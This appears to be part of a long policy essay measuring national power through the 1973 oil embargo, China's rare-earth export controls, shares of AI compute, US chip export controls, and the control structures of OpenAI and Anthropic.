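Licklider thinks American policy would have been much the same without the embargo. The government already wanted a negotiated exchange of land for peace, and Kissinger worried more about a clash with the Soviet Union than about oil. The war alone gave him a strong reason to mediate. The embargo may well have added urgency, but nobody can say how much, because the war and the embargo happened at the same time.

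The exporters accepted far less than they had demanded. When they lifted the embargo, Israel still held nearly all the land it had captured in 1967. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told President Nixon that the exporters would review their decision in June, which implied that they might reimpose the embargo if talks stalled. He called the review a face-saving device for the hardliners and advised Nixon to say that the exporters had lifted the embargo without conditions.

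Baldwin cited the embargo's effect on American foreign policy as evidence that power resources are not very fungible. If Licklider is right, the effect was smaller than Baldwin assumed. But the case still supports Baldwin's general view, because the exporters' control of oil was much more useful for making money than for influencing Israel.

### The embargo and the price rise

Most of the economic damage in the oil crisis came from a price increase that was decided separately from the embargo, although people often attribute the whole crisis to the embargo. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which included non-Arab states such as Iran and Venezuela, raised the price of oil from about $3 a barrel to about $12, mainly to earn more for its members.

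The embargo itself failed to isolate the United States because tankers can easily sail to a different port, as the economist M. A. Adelman explains in the Cato Institute's *Real Oil Problem* (2004). If Arab oil goes to Japan instead of America, Iranian oil can go to America instead of Japan. Relative to its needs, the United States had slightly less oil than Japan and slightly more than Western Europe.

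The exporters cut total output, which could hurt everyone, but the cuts were small and brief. Saudi Arabia cancelled the monthly cuts in early December 1973, and in January the exporters ordered a 10 percent increase. Adelman blames the price rise largely on panic among buyers. The embargo contributed to that panic, so it indirectly did some economic harm.

The long queues at American petrol stations also had other causes. CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* notes that shortages had begun in the summer, before the war. The American government controlled the price of domestic oil, which discouraged companies from producing more.

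Sanctions normally cost the country that imposes them, but the price rise let Arab governments restrict oil sales and still earn more. An exporter that sold 100 barrels at $3 earned $300. If it cut its sales by 10 percent while the price rose to $12, it earned $1,080.

This wealth probably affected foreign policy more than the embargo did. The countries of the European Community gradually moved towards the Palestinian position, and in 1980 they endorsed Palestinian self-determination. Hardly any of the Dutch, Canadian or American officials and experts Licklider interviewed attributed the shift in their countries' policies to fear of another embargo. Arab states had become important customers, and governments did not want to offend them.

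### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong when hot, which makes the metals useful in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals from each other takes many chemical steps and produces toxic waste.

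On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require an export licence for each shipment of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It approved licences slowly, and in May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its car models in Japan, and several European parts suppliers shut down production lines.

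The two governments then bargained in stages.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and raised tariffs to 125 percent | Raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent |
| May 2025 | Cut tariffs to 10 percent but issued few licences | Cut tariffs to 30 percent, then restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane |
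| June 2025 | Agreed to issue licences faster | Agreed to lift the restrictions it had imposed in May |
| September and October 2025 | Announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese ones | Extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and threatened another 100 percent tariff |
| November 2025 | Suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans | Suspended the subsidiary rule for a year and cut tariffs by 10 percentage points |
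| November 2026 | Extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Tightened its controls on AI chips |

The Ministry of Commerce announced the latest extension on 9 November 2026 as part of a wider suspension of Chinese trade measures, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licence requirement of April 2025 remains in force. A separate ban on selling other critical minerals to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

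### Other reasons for the American concessions

The tariff cut of May 2025 is weak evidence of Chinese leverage, because the United States would probably have cut its tariffs on China even without the magnet shortage. The 145 percent tariffs had nearly stopped some trade, American retailers were warning of empty shelves, and share and bond prices had fallen sharply in April. Trump had also paused the highest tariffs on most other countries, even though they had no rare earths to withhold.

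The November 2025 agreement is stronger evidence. American governments had long treated export controls as a matter of national security and refused to trade them for commercial concessions, but in this agreement the United States suspended its new rule on subsidiaries and China suspended its new rare-earth controls, each for one year. The exchange was explicit, so it meets Dahl's condition that the two sides' actions be connected.

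But China's leverage was better at stopping new American measures than at removing old ones, and much of what China gained was a return to an earlier position. The restrictions that the United States lifted in June were only weeks old, and Washington had imposed them partly because China was slow to issue licences. The rule on subsidiaries was also new. Even after the November agreement, American tariffs on Chinese goods were higher than they had been in January 2025, and higher than those on goods from Japan or the European Union.

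The United States also got less than it wanted. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, says that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. A former Chinese diplomat told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington takes a harder line.

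This has not stopped Washington from acting against China. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. At the meeting, Xi pressed Trump over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. One analyst told Reuters that China had made progress on Taiwan, but there is no public evidence that rare earths were the reason. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, when they may extend the truce.

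### Control of central points in a network

Oil tankers could change course in 1973, but in 2025 car companies had almost nowhere else to get the magnets they needed. A theory from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) helps explain the difference. The two political scientists argue that in many global networks, most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through to learn about its rivals (the panopticon effect) or cut them off (the chokepoint effect).

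Suppose ten countries all trade directly with each other. There are 45 links, and if one country stops selling to another, the target can still buy through any of the other eight. If all ten instead trade only through a single hub, there are ten links, and whoever controls the hub can isolate a country by cutting its link.

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. The United States could threaten SWIFT and its member banks with penalties even though it did not own the company.

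Hirschman's account mainly concerns how much one country needs another, and the theory adds the seller's position in a network. Two sellers might each supply a third of a country's imports, but if only one controls a hub, only that one can both cut off its own supply and stop other sellers from replacing it. Kitchen similarly argues that analysts should consider a state's position in a network and whether resources are concentrated or dispersed, as well as their volume.

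China's refineries are a hub of this kind, since even ore mined elsewhere often goes to China for processing. Licensing also lets officials ask who will use each shipment and for what, so they can learn about foreign supply chains while deciding whom to cut off. The October 2025 controls extended to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules already covered foreign chips made with American technology.

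Buyers can get around a hub's export ban by importing through third countries. In December 2024, China banned sales to the United States of antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico then jumped, and some of that metal had probably come from China.

### Stockpiles, substitutes and new mines

The oil exporters' leverage lasted for years but not decades. The price rise encouraged people to use less oil, power stations to switch to other fuels and companies to drill elsewhere. Rich countries agreed in 1974 to hold emergency stocks. By early 1994 the inflation-adjusted price of oil was back to its pre-crisis level, and OPEC had a much smaller share of world production, according to Resources for the Future's *Twenty Years After the Energy Crisis*.

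Japan's experience with rare earths is less encouraging for buyers. In September 2010, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing boat captain, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan largely stopped. Japan then lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company, built up stocks and found ways to use less. By the end of the decade, it had cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. But it still got nearly all its dysprosium and terbium from China, so the carmaker Suzuki ran short in 2025, fifteen years after the first disruption.

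Some remedies take much longer than others. A company can build up a stock in months if it can find a seller. China's export licences make this harder, and Chinese officials reportedly warned foreign companies not to hoard. Designing and testing a motor that needs less dysprosium can take several years. Building a refinery also takes years, and opening a mine often takes more than ten.

Because the rare-earth market is small, governments can solve the problem cheaply. Even a few billion dollars is little compared with the cost of idle car factories. But private investors see little profit in it, especially as China can lower its prices and bankrupt new competitors. In July 2025 the US Defense Department therefore bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for two common magnet metals, nearly twice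 the market price at the time.

Using the controls has therefore weakened China's future leverage. Governments had known about the danger since 2010, but they spent far more on other sources of supply after the factories stopped. The loss will be gradual, because new suppliers such as Lynas, which began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, make only small amounts.

China could slow the process by exporting freely again, since low prices and reliable supplies would make new refineries harder to justify. Extending the suspension by only two months keeps Washington worried about January, but it also speeds the process up by giving carmakers a reason to look for another supplier.

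## National shares of computing power as a measure of AI power

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, and many analysts now count it much as Singer's team counted steel. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. As with rare earths, supply runs through a few central points. According to Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips. American law governs who may buy most of them.

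### Counting operations and chips

Analysts count compute either by the work that went into one model or by the chips that a country has. For a single model, they estimate the number of arithmetic operations in its training with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many.

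To add up different chips, researchers convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

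These figures are theoretical peak speeds. A chip with slow memory or poor software may do much less useful work than its rating suggests, so the figures probably overstate the performance of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Huawei ahead of Nvidia as China's main source of compute, but only by these specifications. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

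### The American and Chinese shares

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share higher, at 78 percent, for the first half of 2026. The same report puts China's share of the number of chips at about 18 percent. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average elsewhere, and counting chips, as the Composite Index counts soldiers, would nearly double China's measured share.

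Smuggling is the largest known gap in the data. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, including 1.3 million from legal and domestic chips. If that 1.3 million is right, China has between 9 and 17 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, depending on the smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to include both smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, puts China's share at about an eighth.

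Some of the evidence for chip smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

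Older estimates relied on public reports of large data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a list of more than 500 systems and attributed 75 percent of their combined performance to the United States and 15 percent to China. Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose their systems, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds.

The datasets also count different things. Customs records suggest where a chip is, and company accounts suggest who owns it, but neither shows who uses it. A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia, which would count towards Malaysia's share by location and perhaps an American company's share by ownership. In all the estimates, the United States has several times as much compute as China, but they are too rough to show whether the ratio is five to one or eight to one.

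### The case for compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to measure and control than the other inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, and large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide, whereas companies can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost.

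Compute is also excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. If a company fills a data centre with its own training run, nobody else can use those chips until the run ends. This control is more valuable when chips are scarce. CNAS (2026) argues that chip production had become the binding constraint on new AI data centres and that this gave the United States more leverage, since every chip it sells to a rival is one that an American company cannot have.

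The third argument is that more compute tends to produce better models. Developers have found for years that models improve fairly predictably when trained with more operations, and the companies with the most compute have usually had the best models. But compute is a much less reliable guide to which of two particular models is better. DeepSeek's R1, built on V3 with a modest amount of further training, was much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 405B, which had used over ten times as many operations. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, partly because its training data was carefully selected.

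### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Rankings of countries' AI strength often combine compute with many other factors. The best known is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from the same Stanford institute. It puts dozens of indicators on a common scale and groups them into pillars, such as research, the economy, infrastructure, policy and public opinion. A country's score is a weighted average of its pillar scores. In the late 2025 edition, the United States scored about 79 out of 100 and China about 37, with India third at about 22.

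Stanford supplies default weights, which visitors to the site can change, so the ranking is as open as Singer's index and its weights are just as arbitrary. A more basic problem is that it mixes so many indicators. The policy pillar, for example, includes how often legislators mention AI, so a parliament can raise its country's score by debating AI without acting on it. As the name "vibrancy" suggests, the score describes how much AI activity a country has, so an American score twice China's does not mean that the United States has twice the ability to get something done.

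### Laws that use training compute as a trigger

Some laws use the number of operations used to train a model to decide whether it needs closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

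The threshold is a proxy for dangerous capability, which is hard to measure and impossible to measure before the model exists, but a developer can estimate compute in advance from its plans. The Act treats the number as a rebuttable presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

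Some correction is necessary, since V3 used only a third of the operations that trigger the presumption. The rule also doesn't count the compute a company uses after training to let a model reason longer about each question. As chips improve, more models pass the threshold. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s passes the European threshold in about three days.

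### Four comparisons of the United States and China

The table compares the two countries in 2026 by compute and by three things that compute might be expected to produce.

| Comparison | United States | China | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72 percent | About 10 percent | United States, about 7 to 1 |
| Best model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December | 368 | 337, for the best open-weight model | United States, by about three months |
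| Adoption of its models abroad | Far more revenue | Strong in free, downloadable models | Depends on what is counted |
| Influence over other governments' rules | Dutch, Japanese and Malaysian export rules | American rules on chips and blacklisted companies | Neither clearly |

The second row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026). Raschka takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

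The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag in 2026 at four months. The true gap between the countries could be larger, because American companies may have stronger unreleased models. It could also be smaller, because Raschka leaves out Chinese models with private weights. Dan Wang's Hoover Institution essay *America and China* puts the American lead at six to nine months.

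The gap also depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking skills. The best open model for hacking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A three-month lag hardly matters to a shop that wants a chatbot, but it may be serious for a bank if attackers can already use a model that finds flaws in the bank's software.

The American lead of seven to one in compute has produced a lead of only a few months in models. One reason is that most American compute does not train new models. Google, for example, divides its chips among research, advertising, search and cloud customers, while a rival needs only enough chips for its own training run. Ideas also spread quickly through published papers. American investigators also accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their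 own models on them.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report found that startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairmen recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American alternative.

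Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese AI models but have paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

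Revenue is a poor measure of how widely AI models are used. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2025 that new Chinese models had about 17 percent of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with about 16 percent for new American ones. Downloads don't show how many people use a model either, since a single download may be by a student or by a company with millions of customers.

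American compute even helps Chinese models spread, because American cloud companies offer them to customers on American chips (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). A data centre used this way raises the United States' figure in the first row of the table and China's figure in the third.

Whether this adoption gives China power depends on what China could make the users do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. The committee cites Chinese researchers who describe a strategy to create lasting dependence through cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

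By Hirschman's test, the dependence is so far modest. DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could easily switch away from most of the others. China could cut off the supply of magnets but not a model that a company has already downloaded, though it could withhold the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. This gives China potential power, but probably not much while American models of similar quality exist. Hidden flaws or biases in the models would affect users more directly, but would stop working if users discovered them.

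The clearest effect on American behaviour so far is a bill, presumably unwelcome in Beijing, to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. It advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Influence over other governments' rules

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines after the United States pressed them to. American leverage came mostly from its alliances with both countries and from American parts in the machines, rather than from its data centres. Control of chips gave the United States leverage more directly in the Gulf. G42, an AI company with close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems as it sought American chips and an investment from Microsoft. In July 2025 Malaysia,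 which wanted American chips for its own data centres, began requiring permits to re-export them, though it was also bargaining with the United States over tariffs.

China's best result came from rare earths. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume some sales to China to restart shipments of Chinese materials. China thus changed an American rule about AI by using a resource that measures of compute leave out. The European Union has far less compute than either country, but its AI Act binds American companies because they want to sell to Europeans.

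### American chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said they wanted to limit the Chinese military's use of AI. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

Unlike the oil embargo, the controls can work without changing minds in Beijing. The Arab exporters needed a shortage to hurt the economy and then to move politicians, whereas Washington mostly wanted the shortage itself. For that, it needed sellers such as Nvidia and TSMC to comply, allies to cooperate and smugglers to fail.

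The effect on China's stock of chips looks large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

To estimate achieved control, an analyst has to compare these figures with what China would have had without the export controls. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had usually accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If China would otherwise have kept buying a fifth of the world's new AI compute, the controls have roughly halved its share. But China might have fallen behind anyway for lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around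 $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings.

The effect of export controls on models is much smaller and harder to show. Chinese models were behind American ones before the controls and are a few months behind now. Without the controls, they might have caught up, or they might still be a few months behind. Supporters of the controls can point to DeepSeek's delay, and critics can point to the efficient methods that Chinese engineers developed because they were short of chips.

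In 2025, Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with U.S. export controls. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, contrary to what American chipmakers had hoped. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia had sold no H20s in China in the previous quarter. China had been subsidizing its own chip industry since 2014, before the controls, but the controls gave every Chinese AI company a reason to support that policy.

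People disagree about how long the advantage will last. A Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the controls, but Epoch's production figures count against this claim, and Huawei had a commercial interest in making it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports more cautiously that Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and were starting to train them.

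Opponents of the controls argue that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* disagrees, arguing that China has let foreign companies in only until it could copy them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these exports would more than double the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Anthropic also wants tighter controls, which would restrict its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia wants looser ones and would profit from the sales.

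Washington has also used the export controls for bargaining, which conflicts with using them to deny China chips. A promise to sell chips is useful in bargaining only if the seller will deliver them, and each delivery reduces China's shortage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between dealmaking and strict enforcement, and predicts a policy between the two.

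The United States got less than it sought partly because it used its position poorly. The first export rules let Nvidia sell a slightly modified chip, the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, and enforcement against smugglers was weak. But even perfect controls on chips would not stop Chinese engineers from reading papers or learning from the answers of American models.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

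In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, throughout their economies than by inventing them first or dominating the industry that makes them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the stronger economy because it adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and many kinds of chips, but American businesses made more use of computers.

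Spreading a technology takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. American universities trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and common standards let a method that worked in one factory work in the next. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China averaged about 14th in the world on international indicators of innovation but about 47th on indicators of diffusion. Assessments based on China's laboratories and patents had therefore overrated the country.

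In Ding's view, the scores of the best models matter less than how many hospitals, farms and factories use AI well. This also changes how to read the House report. If Airbnb uses Qwen to answer its customers more cheaply, most of the gain goes to Airbnb and its guests, and a Chinese model has raised American productivity. The chairmen may still be right to worry about dependence, but they would have to weigh it against that gain.

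The main objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to improve itself. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a country a few months ahead might improve its models so fast that its rival never catches up, even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. Rhodium Group considers this possibility, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, central to the debate over American controls. Ding's history also covers only three industrial revolutions, each of which took decades, and he chose the important technologies with hindsight.

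Military and intelligence uses are another exception, because a few hundred specialists with the best hacking model could do great damage even if no one else in the country used AI. China may also be correcting its weakness. In August 2025, its government announced a plan to bring AI into most parts of the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Diffusion also depends on compute, because every use of a model requires chips.

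### Kitchen's four questions

Kitchen recommends measuring power one field at a time, and asks four questions of any measure within a field. The first is what causal theory links the measure to an effect. The theory linking compute to training the best model is fairly good, because more chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. The theory is weaker for making foreign companies rely on a country's models, since price and freedom to modify the model also matter. Compute helps a country change another government's laws mainly if that government wants chips and cannot get them elsewhere.

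Kitchen also asks what kind of advantage matters, such as rank, the size of the gap or distance from the leader. If the first country to automate AI research gains a lasting lead, being first is almost all that matters, and three months could be decisive. If Ding is right, a country three months behind loses little, and the gap that matters is in how widely people use the technology.

The answer affects the third question, which statistical measure to use. A country's share of world compute is a suitable measure for a contest between two countries' leading companies, although the largest cluster that one company can use for a single run would be a better one. For diffusion, compute per worker is more informative. China has about four times the American population, so an American lead of 7 to 1 in total compute is a lead of nearly 30 to 1 per person.

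Finally, Kitchen asks whether the data are good and warns against starting from whatever figures are available. The figures for American companies are decent, but those for China are uncertain by a factor of almost two. Even with good ownership figures, a national share may count companies' chips as the state's. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The American government can forbid these companies from selling chips or computing time to China, but it does not own the chips and, in ordinary times, does not decide which models run on them.

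## Money and control in AI companies: OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies own most of the world's AI chips, so whoever controls the companies has a large say in which models run on those chips. One way to identify who controls a company is to see who has invested the most money. This works fairly well in an ordinary company, because each share usually carries one vote and anyone with more than half of the shares can choose the directors. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, separated investment from voting power because they wanted to raise enormous sums without letting investors decide how to handle a dangerous technology.

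### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and the board's duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

By late 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and reportedly had a claim to 49 percent of the subsidiary's profits. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, but it had no seat on the board. The board consisted of three insiders (Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

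On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft heard about it minutes before the public did. The table lists the main attempts at influence over the next five days.

| Date | Who acted | Target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Four directors | Altman | Leave the company | He lost his job at once |
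| 17–19 November | Four directors | OpenAI's staff | Carry on under an interim chief executive | Brockman and several researchers resigned, and the interim chief, Mira Murati, tried to bring Altman back |
| 18–19 November | Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI executives | The board | Reinstate Altman and resign | The board refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider |
| About 19 November | The board | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Lead OpenAI and merge the two companies | Amodei reportedly declined |
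| 20 November | Microsoft | Altman, Brockman and their colleagues | Join a new Microsoft laboratory | Altman and Brockman agreed but never started |
| 20–21 November | More than 700 of about 770 employees | The board | Resign and reinstate Altman, or they might leave for Microsoft | Altman returned, and three of the four directors left |
| 21 November | The board | Altman | Stay off the board for now and accept an investigation | He accepted both conditions |

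Counting money or votes would not have shown who was in charge of OpenAI. Microsoft had the most money but could not stop the board from dismissing Altman. The board had the votes to dismiss him, but it could not make people work for a successor, and OpenAI was worth very little without its staff.

Microsoft's money mattered because it made the employees' threat to leave believable. Microsoft had the chips, a licence to OpenAI's technology and, according to the employees' letter, jobs for all of them. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of Altman's return was 10 percent if the staff were content to stay, whatever Microsoft offered. If they threatened to leave, it was 40 percent with no employer ready to hire them all and 90 percent with Microsoft's offer. The offer then added nothing if the staff were content to stay and 50 percentage points if they threatened to leave, so nobody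 can credit a fixed share of the result to Microsoft's money.

Money may also have influenced the employees. Many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal at risk. Their letter is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than the number of signatures suggests.

The board also used its authority poorly. It gave the staff almost no explanation, had no permanent successor ready, and lacked Microsoft's support. A better-prepared board might have kept enough people to carry on, but employees would still have been free to quit.

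Microsoft gained little formal control from the crisis. It received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that his conduct had not required his removal.

### The 2025 restructuring of OpenAI

Investors had more success when they attached conditions to money they had not yet paid. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

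The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, owned no part of OpenAI but could have gone to court to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

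Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, and the attorneys general, who owned no shares, preserved the nonprofit foundation's control of OpenAI. That control may be weaker in practice than on paper, because at first nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If they had used the foundation's right to remove the company's directors, they would mostly have been removing themselves.

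The arrangement may not last. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public but that the sale might "be a while". A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. Investors could then influence the rules again by declining to buy shares.

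### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes two bodies that hold most of the voting power.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board through a special class of stock that carries no other general votes and no claim on profits. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS. The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

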